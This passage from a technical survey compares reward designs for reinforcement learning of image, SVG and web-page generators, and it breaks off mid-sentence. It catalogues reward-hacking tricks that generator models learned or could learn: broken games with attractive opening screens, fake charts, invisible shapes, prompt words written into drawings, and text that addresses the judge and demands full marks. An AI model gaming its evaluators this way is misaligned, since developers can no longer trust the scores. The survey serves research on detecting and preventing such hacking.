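Most of these results are unsurprising, since removing a term mainly lowers the measure it rewards. But removing the reasoning check unexpectedly lowered the CLIP score by 0.032, from 0.345 to 0.313. Xing and colleagues conclude that rewarding coherent thought is important, but the term doesn't measure coherence. Missing plans don't account for the drop either. If the 14.7% of answers without plans scored 0.304, as a model trained without plans did, and the rest scored 0.345, the average would be 0.339, well above the observed 0.313. Chance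 differences between training runs may explain some of the gap.

### Rules combined with a judge

Some qualities, such as whether two boxes overlap, have an exact answer, while others, such as whether a page looks attractive, do not. *CogEvol* (2026), a report by the CogEvol Team on models that produce teaching materials, assigns the exact questions to rules and the subjective ones to a vision-language judge. For slides, the reward is

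$$R_{\mathrm{slide}} = 0.6\,\mathrm{VLM} + 0.4\,\mathrm{rule},$$

with both parts on a scale from 0 to 5. The judge rates how faithfully the rendered slide presents the requested content. The rules measure how much of the canvas is in use, whether elements collide, whether tables overflow and whether charts have sensible geometry.

A programming error normalised coordinates at the wrong step, so the rules gave too little signal to influence the layout, despite their weight of 0.4. At the worst point, content fidelity had risen by 0.46, but the layout score had fallen by 0.31 and 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. After the fix, a 4-billion-parameter model improved on both content fidelity and layout. The team changed other things between these rounds, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled ablation.

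Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CommerceVibe*, provide the controlled comparison. Their 9-billion-parameter model receives product photographs and a design request, and writes an advertisement as a web page in HTML and CSS. Rules check the text (overflow, overlap, size and contrast), the products (presence, cropping, prominence and overlap) and the layout (canvas bounds, balance and empty space). If check $d$ gives a score $q_d$ out of 100, the rule reward is

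$$R_{\mathrm{rule}} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{S-40}{10},\,-1,\,1\right), \qquad S = \sum_d \frac{w_d q_d}{100} - \text{penalties},$$

where the weights $w_d$ add up to 50 and serious errors incur the penalties. For the other half of the reward, a judge gives six ratings from 1 to 5, including visual appeal, readability and the accuracy of the text. A weighted sum turns these into a score $V$ out of 50, with extra deductions for ratings of 1 or 2, and

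$$R_{\mathrm{pref}} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{V-25}{12.5},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

The combined reward is the average of $R_{\mathrm{rule}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{pref}}$. Xu and colleagues trained three versions of the same supervised model, using the rules alone, the judge alone, and both. Five e-commerce designers then rated the results out of 100 without knowing which system had made them. The table covers 1,300 requests, 160 of which supplied more than one product image.

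| Training | Rule score, all | Judge score, all | Expert score, all | Judge score, several images | Expert score, several images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 48.0 | 39.3 | 81.6 | 40.0 | 78.2 |
| Rules only | 48.9 | 43.4 | 87.3 | 40.6 | 83.0 |
| Judge only | 48.5 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 75.5 |
| Both | 49.2 | 44.8 | 90.0 | 44.1 | 87.3 |

The experts' ratings are the best evidence for this view, because they were not part of any reward. The combination of rules and judge came first overall, and the rules alone beat the judge alone. Training on the rules also raised the judge's score more than training on the judge did, perhaps because exact measurements gave GRPO a clearer difference between rollouts.

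With several product images, training on the judge alone raised the judge's score by 1.0 but lowered the experts' score by 2.7. This fits the definition of reward hacking, but the evidence is limited because the experts saw the output of only one training run per method on 160 requests. A judge that looks at the whole page may well miss a missing product or an overlap between two products, which the rules measure directly.

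Another ablation removed one group of rules at a time. The layout score fell by 4.47 points out of 100 without the layout rules, the text score by 2.15 without the text rules, and the product score by only 0.50 without the product rules. Removing the text rules also raised the product and layout scores by about 1.5 points each, which suggests that the groups compete for space on the page.

### Games that could not be played

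The limits of a picture score are even clearer for interactive pages than for editable graphics, because a button that does nothing can look exactly like one that works. The models in *CogEvol* also write web pages with simulations, diagrams and games, and the first reward for these pages judged only static images. In one run, games made up a third of the training batch, yet their score fell by 12.1 points. The model had learned to produce attractive opening screens for games that did not work.

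The team added a program that operates the page's controls in a browser and records what changes. The new reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{0.4d_{\mathrm{visual}} + 0.3d_{\mathrm{content}} + 0.1d_{\mathrm{tablet}} + 0.1d_{\mathrm{mobile}} + 0.3d_{\mathrm{interaction}}}{1.2},$$

where each $d$ is a defect score between 0 and 1. This average alone would not have been enough, since a page with no other defects but no working controls would still earn 0.75. A separate rule therefore gives zero to a page if none of the controls that the program can operate has any effect.

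Retraining from the same checkpoint on the same data, with only the reward changed, turned the 12.1-point loss on games into a 5.8-point gain. Under the new measure, a larger model scored 18.8 on games when trained on the old reward and 57.6 when trained on the new one. The damage to the larger model was 9.7 points according to the old judge and 36 according to the new measure.

The new measure was also the training reward, so the human tests matter more. Testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the change and 3 of 30 after it, and all eight games in the later round were playable. The prompts differed between rounds and the samples were small, so the team treats these results only as an indication.

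### Meeting the checks without doing the work

A structural check is also a proxy, so a model may be able to satisfy it without producing what the check is meant to ensure. The table lists some ways this could happen. The developers observed the fake charts and found that timers misled an early control test. The other tricks follow from the published definitions.

| Check | Empty way to satisfy it | What the developers did about it |
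|---|---|---|
| Number of structural tags | Invisible shapes, or one shape split into many | Tracked output length |
| Reasoning markers | Markers around useless text | Asked designers to rate the reasoning |
| Labels fit inside boxes | Tiny text | Reported no test |
| Share of standard elements | Many invisible rectangles | Reported no test |
| Rules for charts | Styled text that imitates a chart | Found it and added a penalty |
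| Controls cause a change | A timer, or a button that draws something meaningless | Corrected for timers only |
| Text does not overflow | Very little text | Penalised pages with fewer than 10 characters |
| Product image present | A nearly transparent image | Used a judge as well |

The tag count in *GVR-Coder* is the hardest of these to reconcile with the view. By this count, the 36 wedges are 36 times as complex as the single circle, so it can reward the fragmentation that structural checks are supposed to prevent. The shift towards more path tags could come from richer diagrams, more fragmented ones or both. The developers argue that stable output length rules out degenerate shortcuts. It does rule out heavy padding, but 38 invisible circles, at about ten tokens each, would add fewer than 400 tokens to an output of 3,000 or more.

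The cleanliness term used by Li and colleagues has the opposite bias but a similar weakness. A file with ten fragments and ten standard shapes scores 0.5, and adding 80 invisible rectangles raises the score to 0.9 without making the drawing easier to edit. Their label check has no minimum text size either. They mention fonts of 12 to 20 pixels, but no reward term enforces that range.

The rules of Xu and colleagues set minimum text sizes and deduct 25 points from pages that leave out nearly all the text, enough to give even an otherwise perfect page the lowest rule reward. But a product image counts as visible at only 5% opacity if it is at least 40 pixels wide and high. A large, faint photograph could therefore pass the tests for both presence and prominence.

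Plain designs can also satisfy these rules without reward hacking. Before any training, the model of Xu and colleagues mostly placed the product images beside basic text and scored 41.1 out of 50 on the rules, close to GPT-5.5's 42.4. The experts rated its designs much lower, at 59.0 out of 100 compared with 78.9 for GPT-5.5's. Adding the judge helped so much because rules like these can exclude certain faults but can't establish that a design is good. Even when the rules and judge were combined, larger learning rates and different KL settings in early trials led to what Xu and colleagues call more severe reward hacking.

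A model doesn't always write nonsense when a check would accept it. The reasoning check used by Xing and colleagues would accept nonsense between the markers, but 19 people with design backgrounds rated the reasoning at 4.61 out of 5 after reinforcement learning, up from 3.92. Supervised training had already taught the model to write useful plans. Once every rollout has the markers, GRPO cancels their reward, so the model gains nothing by replacing a good plan with a bad one.

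*CogEvol* describes the most intensive search for such loopholes. Its slide rules went through five versions, each correcting something the model had learned to exploit. The first test of interactive controls compared the page before and after each action, so a simulation with a running timer passed even if its controls did nothing. The current test first measures how the page changes without any input, then subtracts those changes from the comparison. It still does not check whether a response makes sense, and it excludes controls it cannot operate, such as cards that a player must drag into place.

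This history weakens the claim that rules are safer because their results are exact. A model can exploit an exact measurement of the wrong property as easily as a judge's opinion, though the fault in the rule is easier to correct. The case for checking behaviour and geometry is still strong, because picture scores missed broken games and lowered the quality of advertisements with several products.

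The case for rewarding editable code is less developed. Of the rewards described here, only Li and colleagues' directly favours a circle over a pile of wedges, and its cleanliness term contributes at most 0.3 of a possible 5.1 points. None of the main comparisons measured whether training on such a reward made the files easier for a person to edit.

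## The view that a vision-language judge should score written criteria

A program can measure whether a label fits inside its box, but not whether a drawing of a lighthouse looks like a lighthouse. Some researchers therefore base the whole reward on a vision-language judge. They give it a rubric, a written list of criteria, and it grades the picture on each one.

Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they consider CLIP and aesthetic scores unreliable on flat vector drawings. They also object that a single score for many qualities doesn't show a developer what is wrong with a picture. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator for 500 steps on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS. When the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still scored the picture highly. Grading each criterion separately exposed the fault, because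 the picture scored high for visual quality but low for the details of the prompt.

### Four scores for a diagram

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFIG*, trained models to convert images of diagrams into SVG code. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares each rendered drawing with the target image and gives four scores between 0 and 1. Presence covers whether all the shapes, arrows and labels are there, and layout covers their positions and alignment. Connectivity covers whether each arrow joins the right elements, and details covers text, colours and line styles. The reward is the plain average,

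$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\mathrm{pres}} + r_{\mathrm{layout}} + r_{\mathrm{conn}} + r_{\mathrm{det}}),$$

and a file that fails to render earns 0.

He and colleagues rejected pixel metrics because a misplaced arrow may barely change SSIM while changing what the diagram means. Under their reward, an arrow error that lowers the connectivity score from 1 to 0.6 reduces the reward by 0.1, however few pixels it affects. On 100 annotated examples, the judge's overall score correlated with human ratings at 0.89. Of the four criteria, layout had the weakest correlation, at 0.63.

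The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three sets of diagrams. The last two columns are grades out of 100 from Gemini and GPT-5.2, which used the same four criteria.

| Reward | SSIM | Gemini's grade | GPT's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 72.7 | 67.9 | 79.4 |
| All four scores | 74.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Without presence | 74.4 | 74.6 | 83.9 |
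| Without layout | 74.2 | 74.0 | 83.4 |
| Without connectivity | 74.5 | 75.0 | 84.2 |
| Without details | 74.4 | 74.4 | 83.4 |
| One overall grade from Gemini | 74.3 | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| DINO similarity | 74.0 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| Four scores plus pixel measures | 75.2 | 73.1 | 82.8 |
| Four scores from GPT | 74.4 | 73.9 | 83.1 |

The full rubric ranked first under both judges, GPT and Gemini. A model trained on GPT's scores did worse than the Gemini-trained one even when GPT was the judge, so the policy had probably not just learned what Gemini scores highly. Five of the researchers also compared drawings of 198 diagrams from outside the training data, without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the reinforcement learning version in 39.9% of cases and the supervised version in 25.3%, and rated the rest equally good or equally bad.

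The case for separate criteria is weaker than the case for reinforcement learning in general. The full rubric raised Gemini's grade by 8.0 points, but a single overall grade raised it by 4.8 and DINO similarity by 4.2, so either one alone produced more than half of the gain without separate criteria. Removing one criterion lowered the grade by 0.9 to 1.9 points. He and colleagues ran each configuration once, and elsewhere they report 74.1 instead of 75.9 for what appears to be the same full-reward setup. Differences as small as those between the criteria could therefore be due to chance.

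The pixel result is also weaker evidence against pixel rewards than it looks, because the judge's average was only one of four equally weighted terms in that run and pixel measures had the other three quarters of the weight. He and colleagues acknowledge that a different weighting might work better.

A reward may be able to encourage tidier code without inspecting it. On the main benchmark, simple shapes and lines rose from 78.4% to 85.6% of all drawing elements, although the judge received only pictures. Perhaps a model can place a rectangle more reliably than a free-form path, so accurate drawings tend to use tidier code.

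### Six criteria written for each prompt

VFIG can use one fixed list of criteria because its task always supplies a target image and most diagrams have the same kinds of parts. Text-to-SVG has no target image, and a good drawing of a bee needs different features from a good drawing of a compass. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, write new criteria for every prompt.

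Given only the prompt, Claude first draws an SVG as an example of good work, then writes six criteria, each with a description and a guide to what different grades should look like. Its instructions forbid criteria that would force other drawings to copy the example. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then grades the example against the criteria. The researchers discard the criteria if the example scores below 0.9, and they don't use the example after this check.

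During training, an 8-billion-parameter language model writes eight SVG files for each prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B, which stays fixed throughout, receives the prompt, the criteria and one rendered drawing at a time. It gives each criterion $k$ a grade $s_k$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted mean

$$R = \frac{5s_1 + 5s_2 + 5s_3 + 4s_4 + 5s_5 + 5s_6}{29}.$$

The weights are the same for every prompt. The following grades are invented examples for two drawings made from the prompt "a lighthouse shining over a rocky shore". One drawing is crude but complete, while the other is polished but leaves out the rocks and the beam of light.

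| Criterion | Weight | Crude but complete | Polished but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall concept is readable | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The main components are present | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Shapes and outlines are refined | 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The composition is balanced | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The execution is clean | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The style is coherent | 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The crude drawing earns 17.9/29 = 0.62 and the polished one 20.2/29 = 0.70. The separate grades reflect the missing rocks, but GRPO uses only the total, and the two content criteria account for 10 of its 29 points. A rubric can therefore reward a policy for giving up content to gain polish, much as a preference model can.

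Ran and colleagues evaluate the results with another judge, GPT-5-mini, which gives one overall grade from 0 to 1 and agreed with human ratings better than CLIP or aesthetic scores did. Training raised this grade from 0.432 to 0.693 on illustrations and from 0.395 to 0.683 on icons, well above what the same model reached when trained on CLIP, aesthetic and HPS scores together. The method also worked when GPT-5.5 wrote the criteria instead of Claude. In repeated tests on icons, the grade was 0.646 with GPT-5.5's criteria and 0.662 with Claude's.

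The ablation removes two criteria at a time. The grade for illustrations fell from 0.693 to 0.580 without the criteria on shape and composition, to 0.599 without those on execution and style, and to 0.623 without those on content. Ran and colleagues suggest that content matters least because the language model already matched drawings to prompts fairly well. The remaining criteria also refer to the prompt, so training without the two on content still partly rewards drawing the right thing. GPT-5-mini's instructions list the same six qualities, so a model trained on only four of them starts at a disadvantage.

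Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to pixel generators in *RubricRL*. OpenAI's o4-mini writes ten criteria for each prompt and answers yes or no to each, and the reward is the share of yeses. They tested the results on GenEval, which checks pictures with an object detector and so doesn't rely on the judge. The accuracy of FLUX rose from 81.2% to 89.7%, compared with 85.2% when the same training used CLIP as the reward and 80.2% when it used HPS.

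### Words in place of drawings

Ran and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric, Rubric-S, which graded structure and dropped style. Its five criteria covered the readability of the concept, the main components, the complexity of the subject's shape, its internal detail and the layering of its parts. A sixth item, with a weight of −2, penalised readable text that hinted at the prompt:

$$R = \frac{5s_1 + 5s_2 + 5s_3 + 5s_4 + 4s_5 - 2s_{\mathrm{text}}}{24}.$$

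Despite the penalty, the model increasingly wrote words from the prompt into its drawings, a trick known from training on the CLIP score. GPT-5-mini graded its illustrations at 0.536, lower than in any of the three ablations but above the 0.432 before training.

Ran and colleagues conclude that text remained an easy shortcut under narrow, structural criteria, and that covering complementary qualities matters at least as much as grading strictly. They may be right, but Rubric-S also differed in its wording, grading guides and weights, and no experiment tests these changes separately.

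The penalty may have been too small. Perfectly legible text lowers the reward by at most 2/24, or 0.083, so a label that raises the grades for concept and components by just over 0.2 each still increases the total. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a veto against reward hacking. A veto that set the whole reward to zero when text appeared would have left the model nothing to gain from a label, provided the judge detected it.

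The wording of Rubric-S is another plausible cause of the text-writing. The default rubric's first criterion requires the concept to be clear without readable labels, and its execution criterion counts text shortcuts as a fault. The corresponding definitions in Rubric-S contain neither condition, so a judge that gave a labelled drawing high marks for readability could have been applying the criterion correctly. Each of the three ablations kept at least one of the two conditions, and Ran and colleagues report no text-writing in them. This result fits the wording explanation better than the idea that removing the style criteria was enough to cause text-writing.

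The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini was instructed to penalise text labels severely, so the 0.536 combines any decline in the drawings with a deduction for the words on them. Ran and colleagues don't report how many drawings contained text or how often the training judge detected it.

Text in an image could also influence a judge by addressing it directly, for instance by demanding full marks. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) instructs its judge to treat words in an image as content and never as commands. That should help against such demands, but it doesn't rule out a label that names the missing object, since the label is content.

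### Errors inherited from the judge

A policy trained on a judge's grades also learns from the judge's mistakes. When Feng and colleagues trained a 3.8-billion-parameter generator, its accuracy at drawing the right number of objects rose from 45.6% to 61.3%. The accuracy of a much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter generator went from 25.0% to 24.7%. They found that the judge, o4-mini, miscounted objects in muddled pictures, such as overlapping zebras or tangled bicycles, which the weaker generator produced more often.

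Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They took eight pictures per prompt from the weaker generator before reinforcement learning and kept the four with the highest rubric scores. Counting accuracy among those was 37.5%, so the scores contained useful information about counts. Training may have favoured pictures that o4-mini miscounted, or the small generator may have been unable to learn to count. In a separate check of 1,000 criteria, people agreed with o4-mini 94.8% of the time, but its errors could still be concentrated in one kind of picture.

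Preference models can still predict human choices better than a vision-language judge on familiar material. Kao and colleagues found that HPSv3 picked the preferred image in 74.0% of pairs from its own test set, while Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing the two images directly, picked it in 60.4%. On MMRB2, a benchmark unrelated to HPSv3's training data, both scored 59.4%. A judge may therefore be no worse on unfamiliar pictures, but neither is reliable on pairs this difficult.

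### When grades tie

If a judge gives every rollout in a group the same grade, that group gives GRPO no training signal. Kao and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, the judge in *RULER*, on MMRB2 image pairs, having it grade each image separately and without a rubric. It gave the preferred image the higher grade in 26.5% of pairs. Counting each tie as half a success raises this to 58.0%, which implies that 63% of pairs were ties and that the judge preferred the wrong image in only 10.5%. The tie rate varies with the task. *GenArena* (2026) found 23.5% ties and 18.2% errors for the same judge on edited images.

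Near-ties can do more harm than exact ones. Suppose seven of eight drawings earn 0.600, and the other earns 0.617 because the judge graded it 0.1 higher on one criterion. *RULER* divides by the group's standard deviation, so that drawing's advantage is about 2.6, the same as if it had earned 0.9. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies magnifying trivial differences in this way as a cause of reward hacking. The same problem can arise without a judge, since *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPS scores also barely differ between pictures for the same prompt.

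A rubric makes exact ties less likely because several grades have to coincide, although ten yes-or-no answers still allow only eleven totals. Kao and colleagues replace written grades with the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" for each criterion, which can reflect slight differences. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked 62.5% of the MMRB2 pairs correctly with 20 criteria selected and weighted to fit 256 human choices. *WeLM-Image* (2026) instead gives the judge all the rollouts for a prompt together, so it can compare them before deciding on each criterion.

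### The price of a grade

Finer grading takes more computation. Kao and colleagues estimate that a CLIP-type reward needs about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations per image, a judge without a rubric about 170 times as many, and their 20-criterion method about 3,400 times as many. Scoring four images for each of 10,000 prompts on all 20 criteria takes 800,000 calls to the judge.

Ran and colleagues' judge grades all six criteria in one call per drawing, but a single pass through their 30,737 prompts still takes about 246,000 calls. Writing the criteria, which they can reuse in later runs, cost $2,013, or under seven cents per prompt. However, the method needs no human preference labels, whereas training the CLIP-type preference models took between 137,000 and 798,000 human comparisons.

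## The view that the scorer must keep learning or the optimiser must be restrained

Repaired rewards, structural checks and rubrics all keep the scoring method fixed throughout training. Some researchers see this as the underlying mistake. They argue that any fixed scorer fails under enough optimisation, because training pushes the generator towards pictures that the scorer misjudges. Their remedies either keep changing the scorer or limit how the optimiser can use it.

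The premise goes further than the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which doesn't show that training will find a harmful change. Rodriguez and colleagues trained their SVG models on a fixed reward for 500 steps, and the models still improved on measures that weren't part of the reward. The premise is better supported for learned scores. In *Pref-GRPO*, FLUX pictures became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps of training on HPS, while the HPS score kept rising.

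In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed scorer with one that keeps learning. They fine-tuned FLUX on 13,000 pictures from Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger generator. They then trained a vision-language model to tell those pictures from FLUX's own, and used its output as the reward. They either froze this scorer before reinforcement learning began or kept training it on FLUX's latest pictures. UniGenBench and DPG-Bench in the table measure how well pictures follow their prompts.

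| Scorer | Steps | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Frozen | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 |
| Frozen | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 |
| Updated | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
| Updated | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 |

The frozen scorer helped for the first 50 steps. By step 400 the training reward had risen, but UniGenBench and HPSv3 had fallen below their levels before reinforcement learning. With the updated scorer, all three measures were still rising at step 800. Part of its lead may come from the Gemini pictures, which the method also mixes into the generator's updates.

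### A judge tuned to find artifacts

Hong and colleagues found malformed objects under every reward they tried, so they built ArtifactReward, a scorer for that fault alone. It is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language judge with frozen weights. They tune only its instruction, using about 200 generated images, some well-formed and some malformed.

The starting instruction simply asks whether the image contains artifacts that look unrealistic. In each round, a program collects the images that the judge got wrong, and a language model uses samples of these errors to criticise the instruction and rewrite it. The program keeps the versions that maximise

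$$y \log p_{\mathrm{yes}} + (1-y)\log(1-p_{\mathrm{yes}}),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a malformed image and 0 for a sound one. One tuned instruction directs the judge to irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells it to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\mathrm{yes}} - \log p_{\mathrm{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}} + p_{\mathrm{no}}}.$$

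In the example of the shoes and the chair, HPS scored the malformed picture slightly higher than the well-formed one. ArtifactReward gives the well-formed picture 0.755 and the malformed one 0.269. Adding it to HPS, even at 2% of the weight of HPS, ranks the well-formed picture first. ArtifactReward also separated such pairs better than existing scorers did across a larger set.

The next table shows how the WISE grades changed when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier rewards.

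| Original reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | +0.004 | +0.125 | −0.065 | +0.010 | +0.186 | −0.072 |
| Grounding DINO | +0.025 | +0.145 | +0.067 | +0.003 | +0.113 | +0.003 |
| ORM | +0.013 | +0.085 | +0.004 | +0.025 | +0.056 | −0.014 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | +0.015 | +0.096 | −0.075 | −0.001 | +0.077 | −0.088 |

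Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every run. When the smaller model was trained with HPS, the addition raised realism from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetic grade from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower grade to less exaggerated colour. The table supports this explanation, since the aesthetic grade dropped clearly only where HPS was part of the reward. The smaller model's EvalAlign score also improved, from at most 0.784 under the original rewards to between 0.876 and 0.930 with ArtifactReward.

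ArtifactReward is weak evidence for a scorer that keeps learning. Hong and colleagues call it adaptive, but they tune its instruction only before reinforcement learning, so it is another fixed score during training. Retuning it on the trained generator's mistakes would test the idea better, and its small dataset would make this easy.

### A scorer trained against the generator

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, update the scorer during training. Their generator is Stable Diffusion 3, and a stronger model, Qwen-Image, supplies eight reference pictures for each prompt. The scorer learns to give high scores to the references and low scores to the generator's current output. They then use GRPO to train the generator to raise its score.

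A simple case shows why this should discourage a trick that spreads. After enough training, an ideal scorer of this kind gives a picture $x$ the value

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of $x$ among the references and among the generated pictures. Suppose 20% of the references are glossy but 80% of the generated pictures are. A glossy picture then earns 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, and any other picture earns 0.8. The more often the generator uses the glossy style, the less the style pays. If the two sets match, every picture earns 0.5 and the generator has nothing left to gain.

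Mao and colleagues apply the idea to PickScore and DINO. For PickScore, they retrain the last two layers of the image encoder whenever the generated pictures outscore the references on average, which they treat as a possible sign of reward hacking. For DINO, they freeze the network and train a small classifier on its features. The classifier rates the whole picture and a random selection of small patches, and the reward weights these ratings 0.7 and 0.3. They update the classifier ten times for every update of the generator.

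The reward for reading the text in a picture follows a fixed rule, which they could not train in this way. For that reward, they added the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and a reference, so those results provide no evidence about a scorer that learns.

Twelve experts compared pairs of pictures for 100 prompts in each setting. The percentages the paper highlights come from different rewards, opponents and questions, as the table shows.

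| Reward used by Mao and colleagues | Opponent | Question | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated PickScore | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| Updated PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text reading + CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO trained on text reading | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text reading + CLIP similarity | Stable Diffusion 3 | Match to prompt | 77.6% |
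| DINO classifier | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO trained on DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

In the first row, the updated and fixed versions of PickScore led to almost the same final PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, yet the experts mostly preferred the pictures from the updated one. Training with the updated version still lowered image quality relative to the untrained generator, so updating had not removed the bias. The DINO classifier did better. It beat the untrained generator on all three questions and raised GenEval accuracy from 0.61 to 0.69, although the reward contained no object detector.

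Two details weaken the case somewhat. None of the Flow-GRPO models the experts saw was trained with a KL penalty, which Flow-GRPO's developers recommend. The generated pictures also outscored the references throughout training, which Mao and colleagues treat as a warning sign of reward hacking. The scorer may have adapted too slowly, or the scores may undervalue good references, as the researchers had noticed at the outset.

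A scorer of this kind also learns to recognise the references rather than what people like. When the references were anime pictures, the generator learned to draw anime. If Qwen-Image regularly makes a mistake, the reward will favour that mistake too.

### DINO under two kinds of training

In *FAIL*, Ma and colleagues compared three networks as the basis of the scorer. They describe the gradients of the one based on DINOv3 as easier to hack, but only for one of their two ways of training the generator, so the apparent contradiction with these results is limited to that method.

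The gradient version backpropagates through the scorer into the generator. The score-only version trains the generator using a single number for each picture, as in GRPO.

| Basis of the scorer | UniGenBench, gradient | HPSv3, gradient | UniGenBench, score only | HPSv3, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

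DINOv3 came last on both measures in the gradient version, but it did about as well as the others when the generator received only scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that its network is too small to give reliable gradients, and that it can't be used to check the prompt because it takes no text. The missing text input can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 took no text in the score-only version either. The generator's access to the gradient fits the pattern better, given how easily Croce and colleagues misled DINO by following its gradient.

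Mao and colleagues train with GRPO, so their set-up is similar to the one in which DINOv3 did well. They also never compared DINO with a different kind of updated scorer in the human tests. The two papers are therefore compatible. DINO appears to be a reasonable scorer when the generator can't use its gradient, and a weaker one when it can.

Updating the scorer doesn't make training stable by itself. Score-only training improved quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, even though the scorer was still learning and the objective included a KL penalty. Without the supervised stage, it could collapse within about 100 steps. Gradient training was slower but was still improving at 2,000 steps.

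Ma and colleagues also added their updated scorer to a fixed HPSv3 reward. In the gradient version, UniGenBench rose from 58.50 to 60.88 and HPSv3 from 12.21 to 12.94, and the pictures lost much of their oversaturation. In the score-only version, UniGenBench rose from 61.27 to 64.27 but HPSv3 fell from 12.56 to 11.75. Training on HPSv3 alone gave a lower UniGenBench score than their own method, but no lower than that of the supervised model from which training started, although the paper describes it as degrading UniGenBench.

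### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

Other researchers leave the scorer alone and change how the optimiser uses its scores. *Pref-GRPO* is motivated by the way standardising rewards magnifies small differences. If four pictures have rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, the mean is 0.7015 and the standard deviation about 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four pictures with rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 get the same advantages, though the gaps between their rewards are 200 times as wide.

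Their solution is to have a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in the group. The reward for picture $i$ is its win rate, the share of the other $G-1$ pictures that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of pictures that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}.$$

Win rates spread between 0 and 1 however close the pictures are, but the published formula then standardises them too. Four pictures in strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Pairwise comparison therefore doesn't remove the problem that motivated it. Mean-centred advantages, which Rodriguez and colleagues use in their SVG work, would remove it, because the largest advantage would be 0.0015 in the close group and 0.3 in the spread-out one.

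Win rates ignore how far one picture's score is ahead of another's. With raw scores, one picture with an unusually high score in a group of eight can have an advantage of 2.65. If the eight are in strict order of win rate, the best gets 1.53 however large its lead. A scorer biased towards dark pictures can then no longer give an extremely dark one an extremely large advantage. Comparing two pictures may also be easier than grading each alone.

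In the experiments, FLUX trained on pairwise preferences scored 69.46 on UniGenBench, against 61.30 before training, 58.77 with HPS and 63.62 with UnifiedReward. It also had the highest PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score, none of which any of the runs used as a reward. (These UniGenBench figures come from a different judge and different image settings from those in *FAIL*, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

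Most of this gain probably came from a better judge. In one ablation, the developers kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and only converted its scores into win rates. This raised the UniGenBench score from 63.62 to 64.32, which is 0.70 points of the full 5.84-point improvement. The rest appeared when they switched to UnifiedReward-Think, a model built to compare pictures. Still, the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures that UnifiedReward had caused. The developers conclude that relative comparison is the key to stability, and the reduced drift supports this more than the UniGenBench scores do.

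The comparisons took less time than would be expected from their number. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16. The method also tolerated random errors. When the developers reversed 10% of the preferences, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92, in line with what Plesner and colleagues found for random noise in programming tasks.

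### Flattening or redirecting the reward

When the generator can follow the scorer's gradient, reward hacking resembles the attacks that Croce and colleagues made with tiny changes to a picture. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, therefore train on the lowest score found near each picture. For a reward $r$ and a small distance $\rho$, they approximate this flattened reward with a single step:

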